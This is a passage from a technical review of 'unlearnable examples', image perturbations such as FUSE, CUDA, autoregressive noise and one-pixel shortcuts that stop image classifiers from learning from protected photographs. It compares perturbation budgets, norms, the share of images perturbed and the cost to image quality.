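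Targeted adversarial noise was the exception, because it destroyed test accuracy as thoroughly as any other method but the layers did not go flat. Ye and colleagues conclude that it is conventional poisoning and not true unlearnability. Other experiments support this distinction: networks trained on this noise have the best hidden features in the last-layer test, and Fowl and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy by changing only the labels. The network keeps learning what frogs and trucks look like but attaches the wrong labels to them, whereas with error-minimising noise it learns an easy shortcut and then stops learning. Targeted adversarial noise therefore suits a protector who only wants to ruin a classifier, but its 6 or 7% accuracy is not a good reason to choose it if the aim is for a network to learn nothing from a photograph.

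Even error-minimising noise gives no such assurance outside classification. Ye and colleagues trained networks on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with several tasks for each image, including naming the type of scene, estimating distances and dividing the picture into regions. The noise did little damage to the networks overall. The perturbed images remained useful for tasks such as dividing up the picture, where a network can't easily use a pattern that stands for "kitchen" to work out where the table ends.

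## How far does accuracy fall as the budget grows?

If the trainer uses the images as they are, the best recent perturbations cause nearly all their damage at a quarter of the customary budget. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed each colour value of the CIFAR-10 training images by at most 2/255, and ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.66% to 11.00%. When they raised the limit to 32/255, accuracy fell only to 8.53%. Li and colleagues describe a critical trade-off between hiding a perturbation and degrading the model. Under ordinary training, that trade-off is steep for some methods and almost absent for others, and the share of images that the protector can perturb usually affects accuracy far more than the budget does.

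### The FUSE sweep

FUSE stands for "Full-spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization", where "spectrum" refers to spatial frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry edges and texture. According to Cai and colleagues, most earlier noise depends on its high frequencies, so a trainer can weaken it with a low-pass filter, which removes them. With Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise, for example, such a filter raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 13.54% to 54.16%.

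FUSE trains a small network, the generator, to produce the perturbations. Like error-minimising noise, they are meant to lower a surrogate's loss. But before the surrogate sees a perturbed image, the method deletes a randomly chosen band of frequencies from it:

$$T(x+\delta)=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M\odot\mathcal{F}(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and $M$ is a grid of ones with zeros in the deleted band. Since the band changes at every step, the generator can only keep the loss low by putting a usable signal into all of them. A second term rewards an even spread. If $P(u,v)$ is the share of the perturbation's energy at frequency $(u,v)$, the generator minimises

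$$L\big(f(T(x+\delta)),y\big)-H(\delta),\qquad H(\delta)=-\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\log P(u,v),$$

where the entropy $H$ is largest when the energy is spread evenly. Further terms link the low and high frequencies. They push the surrogate's prediction from the low frequencies towards its prediction from the high ones, where perturbations usually work better, and they keep the high frequencies about as close to the original image as the low ones.

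The table gives ResNet-18's clean test accuracy at each budget. "Filtered" means the trainer applied a low-pass filter that kept frequencies up to half the maximum radius.

| ε | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, filtered | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, filtered | SVHN | SVHN, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66% | 90.41% | 76.27% | 63.20% | 96.05% | 95.93% |
| 2/255 | 11.00% | 15.53% | 1.59% | 5.77% | 11.31% | 14.61% |
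| 4/255 | 10.43% | 13.82% | 1.27% | 4.83% | 10.33% | 11.11% |
| 8/255 | 9.41% | 10.13% | 1.10% | 4.45% | 8.11% | 10.98% |
| 16/255 | 9.36% | 10.08% | 0.99% | 4.14% | 7.98% | 9.30% |
| 32/255 | 8.53% | 9.12% | 0.71% | 2.30% | 5.96% | 7.51% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that a larger budget consistently improves protection and that strength inherently trades off against image quality. The unfiltered columns are weak evidence for this because their accuracy starts so close to chance. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* points out that researchers disagree on what counts as success. Some want accuracy to be as low as possible, while others want it to be close to guessing, since a network that scores well below chance must have learned something. By the second standard, 8.53% on CIFAR-10 is no better than 11.00%. Increasing the budget helps a little more against the filter. On CIFAR-10, filtered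 accuracy falls by about five points between 2/255 and 8/255, but by only one more point by 32/255.

The small budget is sufficient for an unfiltered image even when the perturbation isn't spread over all frequencies. When Cai and colleagues left out the random deletion of bands, unfiltered accuracy at 8/255 was still only 11.13%, although filtered accuracy rose to 57.35%. Spreading the perturbation therefore matters mainly when the trainer filters the images.

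The sweep covers only one method, one network and small images. Seven other networks reached between 10.06% and 15.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations computed on ResNet-18, but they were tested only at 8/255. The collapse must happen somewhere below 2/255, but the sweep doesn't show where. Since images are stored as whole numbers, the only smaller change is 1/255.

### Why a consistent signal saturates early

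Training sets how much weight a classifier gives a pattern, so a large weight can make up for a faint pattern. In the worked example with two measurements, when the protector shifted the pattern measurement by 1, clean accuracy dropped from 75% to 50% by step 15. With a shift of 0.5, the same drop takes about 40 steps, and with a shift of 0.25 it takes about 140. With a shift of 0.1, the drop never happens. The threshold is 0.2, where the pattern's weight in the fully trained classifier becomes just large enough to override the content on clean images. Above that threshold, a larger shift makes accuracy drop sooner but no further.

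Real networks are more complicated, but a perturbation of 2/255 is probably well above the corresponding line if it is consistent. Shifting every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 adds up to about 0.43 when measured along one fixed pattern, as before. That is still about fourteen times the typical total for random noise of 8/255. Cai and colleagues describe FUSE as a class-wise method, which suggests that its perturbations are consistent in this way.

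For several older methods, too, raising the budget above 8/255 seems not to lower accuracy further on CIFAR-10. Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, tested them at 25/255, about three times the usual limit. With every image perturbed, ResNet-18 reached 19.2% accuracy with error-minimising noise, compared with the 19.93% and 16.42% that Huang and colleagues measured for its two forms at 8/255. Targeted adversarial noise gave 8.2%, compared with 6 to 7% in the original tests at 8/255. These comparisons are between laboratories that used different training procedures. The pattern holds less well on CIFAR-100, where error-minimising noise gave 6.9% at 25/255 and its sample-wise form gave 14.81% at 8/255, so a larger budget may still lower accuracy when there are more classes.

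### Methods that need a larger budget

An early method whose strength clearly depends on ε comes from Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*. It tries to make every training step on the perturbed images a step in the wrong direction. The protector trains a network on clean images and computes two gradients. The first, $g'$, belongs to a reversed loss on the clean images, which falls as the network gives the right labels less probability. The second, $g(\delta)$, is the ordinary training gradient on the perturbed images. The perturbations then minimise

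$$1-\frac{\langle g',\,g(\delta)\rangle}{\|g'\|\,\|g(\delta)\|},$$

which is zero when the two gradients point the same way. A trainer who follows the second gradient would then unlearn the clean images.

On ImageNet, ResNet-18 reached 65.70% accuracy without perturbations, 37.58% with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 27.49% with 16/255. On CIFAR-10, the researchers computed the perturbations with ResNet-18, then trained five networks with a procedure they had not used to make the perturbations.

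| Network | ε = 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 90.76% | 66.58% | 48.27% | 31.86% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.16% | 68.15% | 55.34% | 43.14% |
| GoogLeNet | 93.87% | 71.02% | 55.49% | 45.37% |
| DenseNet121 | 93.80% | 70.12% | 49.23% | 38.51% |
| MobileNetV2 | 91.10% | 66.71% | 51.03% | 39.19% |

Here each doubling of the budget lowers accuracy by 10 to 21 percentage points, and even at 16/255 every network stays well above 10%. The training procedure matters about as much as the budget. When the trainer used the procedure the protector had expected, ResNet-18 reached 36.83% at 8/255, lower than the 43.14% it reached at 16/255 under the unexpected one.

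One likely reason is that the method aligns the gradients for a single set of parameters, those of a network already trained on clean images. Training starts from random parameters, where the gradients may point elsewhere, so a larger perturbation can steer it more strongly but still not reliably. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, which several of the same researchers wrote later that year, reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25% at 8/255, so directing the noise better lowered accuracy far more than doubling the budget had.

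CUDA (Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets), a method from 2023, also depends on large changes. It passes all images of a class through the same randomly generated filter, which recomputes every pixel from its neighbours, so the network can learn to recognise the filter instead of the content. The original method sets no limit on the change, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports that it averages about 21.87/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 24.74% accuracy. Clipping every change to the customary budget of 8/255 raised accuracy to 87.45%, close to the 91.45% of a network trained on clean images, so CUDA as published gives little protection within that budget. A filter designed for 8/255 from the start might do better, because clipping cuts off the large changes and leaves the small ones alone, and the result no longer looks like the output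 of one filter.

### The share of images perturbed

All the figures so far apply only when the protector perturbs every training image. If some remain clean, accuracy rises steeply. Huang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 by perturbing a random part of the training set. For comparison, they also trained ResNet-18 on only the remaining clean images.

| Share of images perturbed | Trained on all images, sample-wise noise | Trained on all images, class-wise noise | Trained on the clean images only |
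|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 94.24% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.99% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 91.10% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 87.23% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | 16.42% | – |

With 80% of the images perturbed, the network still reached 86.85% accuracy. Training on the 10,000 clean images alone gave 84.30%, so they account for almost all of that accuracy. Raising coverage from 80% to 100% lowers accuracy by about 67 points. In the FUSE sweep, only the first increase in ε from zero has an effect close to that size.

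The last two columns also show that the network learned little from the perturbed images. Adding 40,000 of them to the 10,000 clean ones raised accuracy by less than three points. This is close to success for someone who only wants their own pictures to be useless. Cai and colleagues report an even smaller gain for FUSE, 0.36 points at the same coverage. However, their clean-only figures match those of Huang and colleagues to the last digit at every share that both papers tested, so they seem to come from the earlier paper. If so, the 0.36 points is a difference between two laboratories' results, and a difference of a few tenths between laboratories is not meaningful.

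*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* runs a harder test, in which 90% of the images are perturbed and only 5,000 are clean. Adding the 45,000 perturbed images to the clean ones raised accuracy from 69.36% to 70.37% with error-minimising noise, and from 71.08% to 80.40% with targeted adversarial noise. This fits the earlier finding that networks learn good features from targeted adversarial noise but attach them to the wrong labels. A few thousand clean images are presumably enough to correct the labels. The noise that gives the lowest accuracy when every image is perturbed can therefore be a poor choice for a protector who can't perturb the whole training set.

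In practice, coverage might also come from many people each perturbing their own pictures. Huang and colleagues simulated a simple version of this by computing two sets of class-wise noise and applying one of them, chosen at random, to each image. Accuracy rose from 16.42% to 25.41%, so the protection held with two different sets of noise, although every image was still perturbed.

### Why a larger ε rarely makes up for missing images

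*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* analyses mixed training sets one gradient step at a time. Let $\alpha$ be the share of perturbed images, $L_u$ the average loss on them, $L_c$ the average loss on the clean images, and $\eta$ the step size. Each step follows the gradient of $\alpha L_u+(1-\alpha)L_c$. If the step is small, the loss on the clean images changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2+\alpha\,\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u\Big].$$

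The first term is what the network learns from the clean images. The second is the effect of the perturbed images, which is zero if the two gradients are at right angles. In that case the network trains as if it had only the clean images, but with the step size multiplied by $1-\alpha$. At 80% coverage it learns a fifth as fast, which longer training can make up for.

The paper assumes that the gradients from clean and perturbed images are at right angles throughout training, but its own measurements contradict this for the early part. After the first pass through the data, the gradients pointed in almost the same direction for five of the eight kinds of noise, with a cosine above 0.99. By the tenth pass, the cosines for all eight were within 0.1 of zero. These measurements also come from networks trained only on perturbed images, not on mixtures. The early alignment helps the trainer, because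 each step on a perturbed image then also improves the network on clean ones. This may be why the mixtures in Huang and colleagues' table do slightly better than the clean images alone.

To do real harm, the second term would have to be negative and larger in magnitude than the first. Ordinary shortcuts are badly suited to this because once the network fits the perturbed images, their loss and its gradient are close to zero, and the clean images determine what it learns next. Raising ε makes the shortcut easier to learn, so the perturbed images probably lose their influence even sooner. Yu and Sakuma's results agree with this. When they perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10 with six older methods at 25/255, ResNet-18 still reached between 86.4% and 93.8% accuracy. Error-minimising noise gave 90.9%, no better for the protector than the 86.85% that Huang and colleagues found with a third of the budget.

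Yu and Sakuma then designed a method specifically for mixed data. Their diagnosis is that the usual two-level problem works against itself when part of the training set is clean, because the protector tries to raise the loss on ordinary images while the trainer lowers it on images of the same kind. Their "parameter matching attack" gives the protector a different target, namely a particular bad network. It runs two surrogates side by side:

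1. Train the first surrogate on clean images together with the protector's images under random wrong labels. This is the bad network.
2. Train the second on clean images together with the protector's perturbed images under their correct labels.
3. After each training step, adjust the perturbations so that the second surrogate's parameters move closer to the first's, and clip them to the budget.

For this method the budget matters a great deal. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, where clean training data gives 94.2%.

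| ε | 20% of images perturbed | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16/255 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25/255 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

At 8/255 the method does no better than older ones, but at 25/255, unlike them, it spoils what the network learns from other people's clean images. When the protector knew which clean images the trainer had, accuracy at 80% coverage was 57.8%. Huang and colleagues' network reached 84.30% when trained on the same number of clean images alone, so the perturbed images did considerable harm. Larger changes can therefore partly compensate for missing coverage, if the protector designs them for a mixture of clean and perturbed images and accepts changes of up to a tenth of the full colour range.

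Yu and Sakuma tested a simple countermeasure, in which a trainer who collects images from several sources trains a separate network on each one and drops any source whose network does badly on clean test images. This identified the perturbed sources every time. They reply that the owner's images then go unused, which is what the owner wanted. That is fair, but the method then achieves only what ordinary unlearnable examples already do, since the trainer still gets a good network from everyone else's images. They also defend the need for at least 40% coverage by arguing that a trainer with enough clean images to dilute the perturbed ones further wouldn't need the protected dataset. This makes sense for the owner of a large dataset but doesn't help someone with a few hundred photographs.

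### Protecting one class or one face

Perturbing a small share of the images can be enough if it includes all of the trainer's images of one class. Huang and colleagues perturbed only the birds in CIFAR-10. The trained network misclassified almost all clean test birds when the noise was class-wise, and somewhat fewer when it was sample-wise, but recognised the other nine classes about as well as before. It rarely mistook anything else for a bird. Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with FUSE, and accuracy on birds dropped to nearly 0%. In a harder variant, Huang and colleagues added perturbed ships from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. The network recognised 60% of clean ships early in training but later lost the ability, so a trainer who stopped early would have kept some of it.

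Huang and colleagues also perturbed the photographs of 50 people in WebFace, a face collection with 10,575 identities, using noise they had computed from 100 people in a different collection. The trained network identified the 50 people in 16% of their clean test photographs and everyone else in 86% of theirs.

The result was different for face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The system compares the features that a network extracts from each photograph, so it needs no class for that person. The researchers measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a matching pair gets a higher similarity score than a non-matching one; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Perturbing all of WebFace reduced the area from 0.9975 to 0.5321. When the researchers perturbed only the images of the 50 people, the network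 still verified those people well, though not quite as well as others. It had learned from the remaining 10,525 identities how to compare faces, and according to Huang and colleagues, 2,622 are enough for a high-quality feature extractor.

This weakens the case for protecting a single face, because the identification experiment is the less realistic one. Fowl and colleagues note that face recognition systems generally learn their features from unrelated people. The systems then identify someone by finding the nearest match among stored photographs. A person who perturbs every picture of themselves has perturbed their whole class, but the system can be trained without that class.

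The same difficulty arises when the trainer starts from a network already trained on clean data. Cai and colleagues tested CLIP, which was pretrained on pairs of images and captions. Without any training on CIFAR-10, it classified 79.21% of the test images correctly. After they trained its last layers on the clean training set, it reached 90.52%. When they perturbed the entire training set at 8/255, it reached 90.19% with error-minimising noise and 86.24% with FUSE. The same FUSE budget left a new network at 9.41%, but it removed only about four of the eleven points that CLIP gained from clean training.

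## Does it matter which norm limits the perturbation?

It matters a great deal, because equal numbers in different norms permit very different images. Apart from CUDA, which has no limit, the methods in the budget comparisons above all worked under an L∞ limit. For a perturbation of $d$ colour values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\ \le\ \|\delta\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so two perturbations with the same largest change can differ 55-fold in L2 length, depending on whether they alter one colour value or all of them. Under an L2 limit of 1, a protector may shift every value by about 4.6/255 or change a single value from 0 to 255. No fixed factor converts one limit into the other, and a method tends to look best in the norm that suits the shape of its perturbation.

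### L2: autoregressive perturbations

Autoregressive noise is the kind that a linear classifier could not separate by class. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, compute each value of the perturbation from its neighbours by a fixed rule:

$$\delta_t=\beta_1\delta_{t-1}+\beta_2\delta_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8\delta_{t-8}.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the bottom-right value in a 3×3 window, and the other eight terms are the window's remaining values.

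1. For every class and colour channel, draw eight random weights that sum to 1. Reject rules that make the values explode or that resemble a rule already chosen.
2. Fill the first two rows and columns of an empty grid with random numbers.
3. Slide the window from left to right and top to bottom, computing one new value at each stop.
4. Cut off the random border, scale the pattern to an L2 length of 1 and add it to the image.

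The random start gives every image its own pattern, but all patterns in a class follow the same rule. A convolutional network can test for the rule with one small filter that contains the eight weights followed by a −1 and returns exactly zero on matching noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the parameters of a three-layer network by hand, and it sorted the isolated perturbations into their ten classes perfectly without any training.

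The protector needs neither a surrogate model nor other people's images. When trained on images perturbed with the same ten sets of rules, ResNet-18 reached 11.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 6.77% on SVHN and 11.65% on STL-10, a ten-class dataset of 96×96 images. Fainter noise is almost as effective, because the filter still returns zero when every noise value is halved. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

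| Noise | L2 length 1 | L2 length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 11.75% | 14.28% |
| Error-maximising | 16.84% | 25.04% |
| Error-minimising | 26.94% | 48.07% |
| Sixteen coloured blocks, class-wise | 15.75% | 47.35% |
| Random, class-wise | 18.45% | 93.76% |

(Elsewhere the paper has the error-maximising and error-minimising figures at length 1 the other way round. The order here agrees with its text.)

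An L∞ limit suits this noise less well because a few of its values can be much larger than the rest. To keep the noise within 8/255, the researchers scaled each pattern down until its largest value met the limit, and accuracy rose to 20.49%. This protected the images less than halving the original L2 length to 0.5 did, so the scaling probably left many patterns shorter than 0.5. Clipping only the peaks would have broken the rule that makes the noise easy to learn. The researchers also point out that the noise is visible as a faint blue chequered pattern against the plain background in a close-up of a horse.

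### L0: the one-pixel shortcut

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changes a single pixel per image, using the same position and colour for all training images of a class. The protector searches for a position and colour that produce a large average change with little variation across the class, so that the pixel stands out in almost every image. This method doesn't need a surrogate model either.

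When Ye and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on such images, its accuracy was 11.98% on CIFAR-10, 10.09% on CIFAR-100 and 3.30% on a 100-class ImageNet subset. Training on clean images gave 94.11%, 75.23% and 69.13%.

This is the smallest change possible by L0. At its largest, it is like the white pixel in the earlier comparison of norms, whose L2 length is almost the same as that of noise moving every value by 8/255. Both also have a PSNR of 30.1 dB, a score that falls as the mean squared difference from the original grows. Yet the noise leaves a faint grain over the whole picture, while the white pixel changes only a dot, which is easy to spot on an enlarged CIFAR-10 image and hard to find in a larger photograph.

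### No norm limit: CUDA

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) gives each class its own random filter, a small grid of weights for a pixel and its neighbours. One randomly chosen weight is 1, and the others lie between 0 and a "blur parameter". After filtering, the protector divides the image by its brightest value to keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

For CIFAR-10, the filter is 3×3 and the blur parameter is 0.3. The eight small weights add up to 1.2 on average, so together they contribute more to a pixel's new value than the main weight does. The protector keeps the random seed private and deletes the originals, because a trainer with matching original and filtered images could work out the filters.

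When each class's training images were blurred with that class's own filter, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.66% to 18.48% on CIFAR-10, from 76.27% to 12.69% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.66% to 8.96% on the ImageNet subset. When Sadasivan and colleagues blurred all of CIFAR-10 with one shared filter, accuracy was still 90.47%. The blur itself therefore lowers accuracy by about four points, and nearly all the rest of the drop comes from the differences between the classes' filters. The network trained with per-class filters recognised 99.91% of test images blurred with their own class's filter, but only 2.53% when each class got another class's filter.

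The researchers chose filtering because they thought more additive noise might destroy an image's content, whereas a blur can change many values a lot, especially along edges, and leave the subject recognisable. Norms are a poor measure of this sort of change. Since the weight of 1 need not be at the filter's centre, a filter can also shift the picture by a pixel, and the division can alter its brightness. A viewer would hardly mind a one-pixel shift, but it changes colour values a lot at every sharp edge. Some of CUDA's average change of 21.87/255 is probably harmless in this way.

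CUDA's blur is still visible. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports a PSNR of 18.8 dB and an SSIM of 0.80 for CUDA on CIFAR-10. SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images.

### What CUDA's extra distortion buys

The same paper tests CUDA*, a version with every change clipped to 8/255. Clipping guarantees a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB, so the mean squared error is less than a thirteenth of the original method's. It also weakened the protection, raising accuracy from 24.74% to 87.45%, as described earlier. The table adds results for other ways of training on CIFAR-10, and for the paper's own noise, which stays within 8/255 by design. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another, and MixUp blends two images.

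| Training procedure | Clean images | CUDA | CUDA* | Own noise, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random changes | 83.93% | 10.35% | 65.47% | 14.70% |
| Shifts and mirroring | 91.45% | 24.74% | 87.45% | 12.87% |
| The same, plus rotation | 92.05% | 29.53% | 89.49% | 18.15% |
| The same, plus greyscale | 88.84% | 23.74% | 80.86% | 17.01% |
| The same, plus CutMix | 93.49% | 23.95% | 81.34% | 10.79% |
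| The same, plus MixUp | 93.87% | 23.54% | 89.05% | 11.05% |

Across all nine procedures in the paper, the distortion beyond 8/255 adds 55 to 66 percentage points to CUDA's protection. But in eight of the nine, the paper's own noise, with a PSNR of 30.2 dB, protects better than the original CUDA. Against a trainer who uses ordinary methods, a protector can therefore avoid the visible blur by choosing a shortcut other than a filter.

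Stronger blur may give more protection against trainers who try to undo it. Weaker blur already defeats ordinary training, but Sadasivan and colleagues also built a countermeasure that tries to learn the inverse of each class's filter. With this countermeasure, the network's accuracy recovered to about 78% at a blur parameter of 0.1, but only to between 38% and 46% at 0.3, depending on the size of the inverse filters. They therefore chose 0.3.

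The larger distortion also seems to help against pretrained networks. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 42.42% accuracy after further training on CUDA images, compared with 94.19% after the same training on clean ones. CLIP reached 86.24% after training on FUSE images, but it is a different network with much broader pretraining, so the gap between the CUDA and FUSE results may not be due to the distortion. The larger distortion did not prevent learning when some images were left clean. With 80% of CIFAR-10 filtered, accuracy was 85.61%, slightly more than the 84.30% from training on the clean 20% alone.

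As noted earlier, a filter designed for 8/255 might protect better than a clipped one, and there is a simple way to build one. Write $s$ for the class's filter, $m$ for the brightest value and $e$ for the filter that leaves an image unchanged, so that the CUDA image is $\tilde x=(x*s)/m$. A protector could move only a fraction $t$ of the way from the original to the CUDA image:

$$x+t(\tilde x-x)=x*\Big((1-t)\,e+\frac{t}{m}\,s\Big).$$

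The result is still the output of a single, milder filter, so the class-specific signal stays intact. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted their noise into the same limit this way. But the fraction $t$ would have to be small. If the largest change in an image is 100/255, $t$ can be at most 0.08, and a filter that mild might not protect anything.

*Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2024) addresses the same trade-off in CUDA between image quality and poisoning effect. It analyses CUDA mathematically, attributes the effect to a bias that the filters introduce for each class, and proposes a method called imperfect restoration poisoning. As the name suggests, the method brings the filtered image back towards the original while leaving a trace of its class. The shared-filter experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, since blur common to all classes makes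 the image look worse but barely affects the network. Removing that blur should improve the image without weakening the shortcut. But the blur that differs between classes is itself the shortcut, so removing it would weaken the poisoning.

### How resolution changes a budget

A budget that suits a CIFAR-10 image can mean something else on a larger one.

| Image size | Change per value if L2 = 1 is spread evenly | L2 length if every value moves by 8/255 | Share of pixels if L0 = 1 |
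|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 4.6/255 | 1.74 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 96×96 | 1.5/255 | 5.2 | 1 in 9,216 |
| 224×224 | 0.66/255 | 12.2 | 1 in 50,176 |

At 224×224, an evenly spread perturbation of length 1 changes each value by less than the step between two stored colour values, so rounding would distort it badly or erase it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues raised their limit to 3 for the 96×96 images, which gives the same 4.6/255 per value as on CIFAR-10. The equivalent limit for 224×224 images is 7.

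The same L∞ limit allows a larger total perturbation in a larger image, even though the limit on each value is unchanged. A classifier adds up small shifts over all values, and a 224×224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32×32 one, so a consistent pattern at 8/255 adds up to 49 times as much. Keeping the limit fixed therefore gives an advantage to someone protecting large images, and Huang and colleagues added to that advantage by using 16/255 on ImageNet.

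With L0, the advantage can go the other way. Suppose a protector changes one pixel in a twelve-megapixel phone photograph and the trainer shrinks the photograph to 224×224. Each new pixel averages about 240 old ones, so the change shifts one new pixel by at most about 1/255. The changed pixel was invisible in the original, but it probably gives no protection after the photograph is shrunk.

CUDA has no perturbation budget to convert, so its settings for larger images were chosen by how the images looked and how well the poisoning worked. These settings are a 9×9 filter and a blur parameter of 0.06. The filter spans 4% of the image's width, while the 3×3 filter used on CIFAR-10 spans 9%. CUDA's results on the two datasets therefore come from different amounts of blur.

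### Comparing methods across norms

On CIFAR-10, methods with similar effects on ResNet-18 can use perturbations of very different sizes, and the order of those sizes changes with the norm. The accuracies below come from different laboratories. The L2 lengths of CUDA's perturbation and of the noise from *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* are estimates based on their PSNRs.

| Method | Largest change to a value | L2 length | Pixels changed | Accuracy |
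|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* | 8/255 | about 1.7 | nearly all | 12.87% |
| Autoregressive | no fixed limit | 1 | nearly all | 11.75% |
| One-pixel shortcut | up to 255/255 | up to 1.73 | 1 | 11.98% |
| CUDA | no fixed limit | about 6.4 | nearly all | 18.48% |

Researchers have dealt with this in three ways, and each can mislead. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues put every method under an L2 limit of 1 to "level the playing field". On SVHN, error-minimising and error-maximising noise then left accuracy above 80%, although Huang and colleagues had reduced it to 8.22% with error-minimising noise under an L∞ limit of 8/255. The L2 limit lowers the maximum L2 norm of such noise from 1.74 to 1, and Sandoval-Segura's group had to change how they optimised the noise because the usual L2 steps did not work. A reader who saw only their comparison could conclude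 that error-minimising noise fails on SVHN, even though it was designed for an L∞ limit and works there.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* instead limits most methods' perturbations in their usual norms. Its own noise, at 8/255, has about 1.7 times the L2 length of the autoregressive noise in the same comparison. The paper also tests Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise at an L2 length of 1, although they originally used about 1.30. The shorter length may partly explain why the noise left accuracy at 23.92% in this comparison, but at 13.54% in the original tests.

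In their main comparison, Sadasivan and colleagues compare CUDA, which sets no limit on the perturbation, with four methods limited to 8/255, and they don't measure distortion for any of them. Even without a limit, CUDA was not the most effective method under ordinary training. Error-minimising noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.20%.

A fairer comparison would match methods by how much change viewers see in the images. Every method has a setting that controls its strength, such as ε, the L2 norm or the blur parameter. Researchers could produce each method's images at several settings, ask viewers to compare them with the originals, and plot the trained classifiers' accuracy against the viewers' ratings. They should reach a given rating by adjusting each method's own setting, not by clipping a filter or an autoregressive pattern. They would also have to use the same original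 images, resolution, share of perturbed images and training procedure throughout, and should round the images to whole colour values before training.

Viewer studies are expensive, but a single automatic score is a poor replacement, since a dot and an all-over grain can both score 30.1 dB. Reporting several scores with all three norms would at least make the differences visible. It would also help to repeat the shared-filter control for every method, applying the same kind of distortion without linking it to the class. Training a network on those images would measure how much image content the distortion destroys, separately from the effect of the shortcut.

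## What do larger perturbations cost the people who use the images?

The legitimate users of protected images are people who look at them and people who train models on them with the owner's permission. For viewers, the picture can get steadily worse as the perturbation budget ε rises. For licensed trainers, even a small perturbation that works has already ruined the dataset, so a larger one does little more harm. A way to remove the perturbation would help them more than a smaller budget would.

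### What a budget guarantees to viewers

The most common score for image quality in this research is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to all colour values on the scale from 0 to 255:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

The result is in decibels, and a higher score means a closer copy. Under a budget of n/255, no value moves by more than n, so the MSE is at most n². This gives a floor:

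$$\mathrm{PSNR}\ \ge\ 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{n}.$$

Each doubling of the perturbation budget lowers the floor by 6 dB. The last column of the table repeats Cai and colleagues' results for FUSE, with ResNet-18 trained on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images.

| Budget | Lowest possible PSNR | Accuracy with FUSE |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1 dB | 11.00% |
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 10.43% |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 9.41% |
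| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 9.36% |
| 32/255 | 18.0 dB | 8.53% |

Increasing the perturbation from 2/255 to 32/255 can lower an image's peak signal-to-noise ratio by 24 dB, a 256-fold increase in squared error. If the trainer does nothing to the images, this lowers the classifier's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, which is very little added protection for so much loss of image quality.

A perturbation reaches the PSNR floor only if it changes every value by the maximum allowed amount, n. If the changes are spread evenly between −n and n, the MSE is n²/3 and the PSNR is 4.8 dB above the floor. The floor also helps check published results, because a perturbation limited to 8/255 cannot produce a PSNR below 30 dB.

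### Measured image quality

Meng, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples*, measured PSNR for several methods on a 100-class ImageNet subset. Their own method hides one picture inside another. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports PSNR for CIFAR-10. The last column converts each PSNR into a typical change per colour value (the square root of the MSE).

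| Perturbation | Images | PSNR | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep hiding, class-wise | ImageNet subset | 36.25 dB | 3.9/255 |
| Targeted adversarial | ImageNet subset | 35.86 dB | 4.1/255 |
| Error-minimising | ImageNet subset | 34.17 dB | 5.0/255 |
| Robust error-minimising | ImageNet subset | 33.96 dB | 5.1/255 |
| Neural tangent | CIFAR-10 | 30.2 dB | 7.9/255 |
| *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* | CIFAR-10 | 30.2 dB | 7.9/255 |
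| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | ImageNet subset | 23.59 dB | 16.9/255 |
| CUDA | CIFAR-10 | 18.8 dB | 29/255 |

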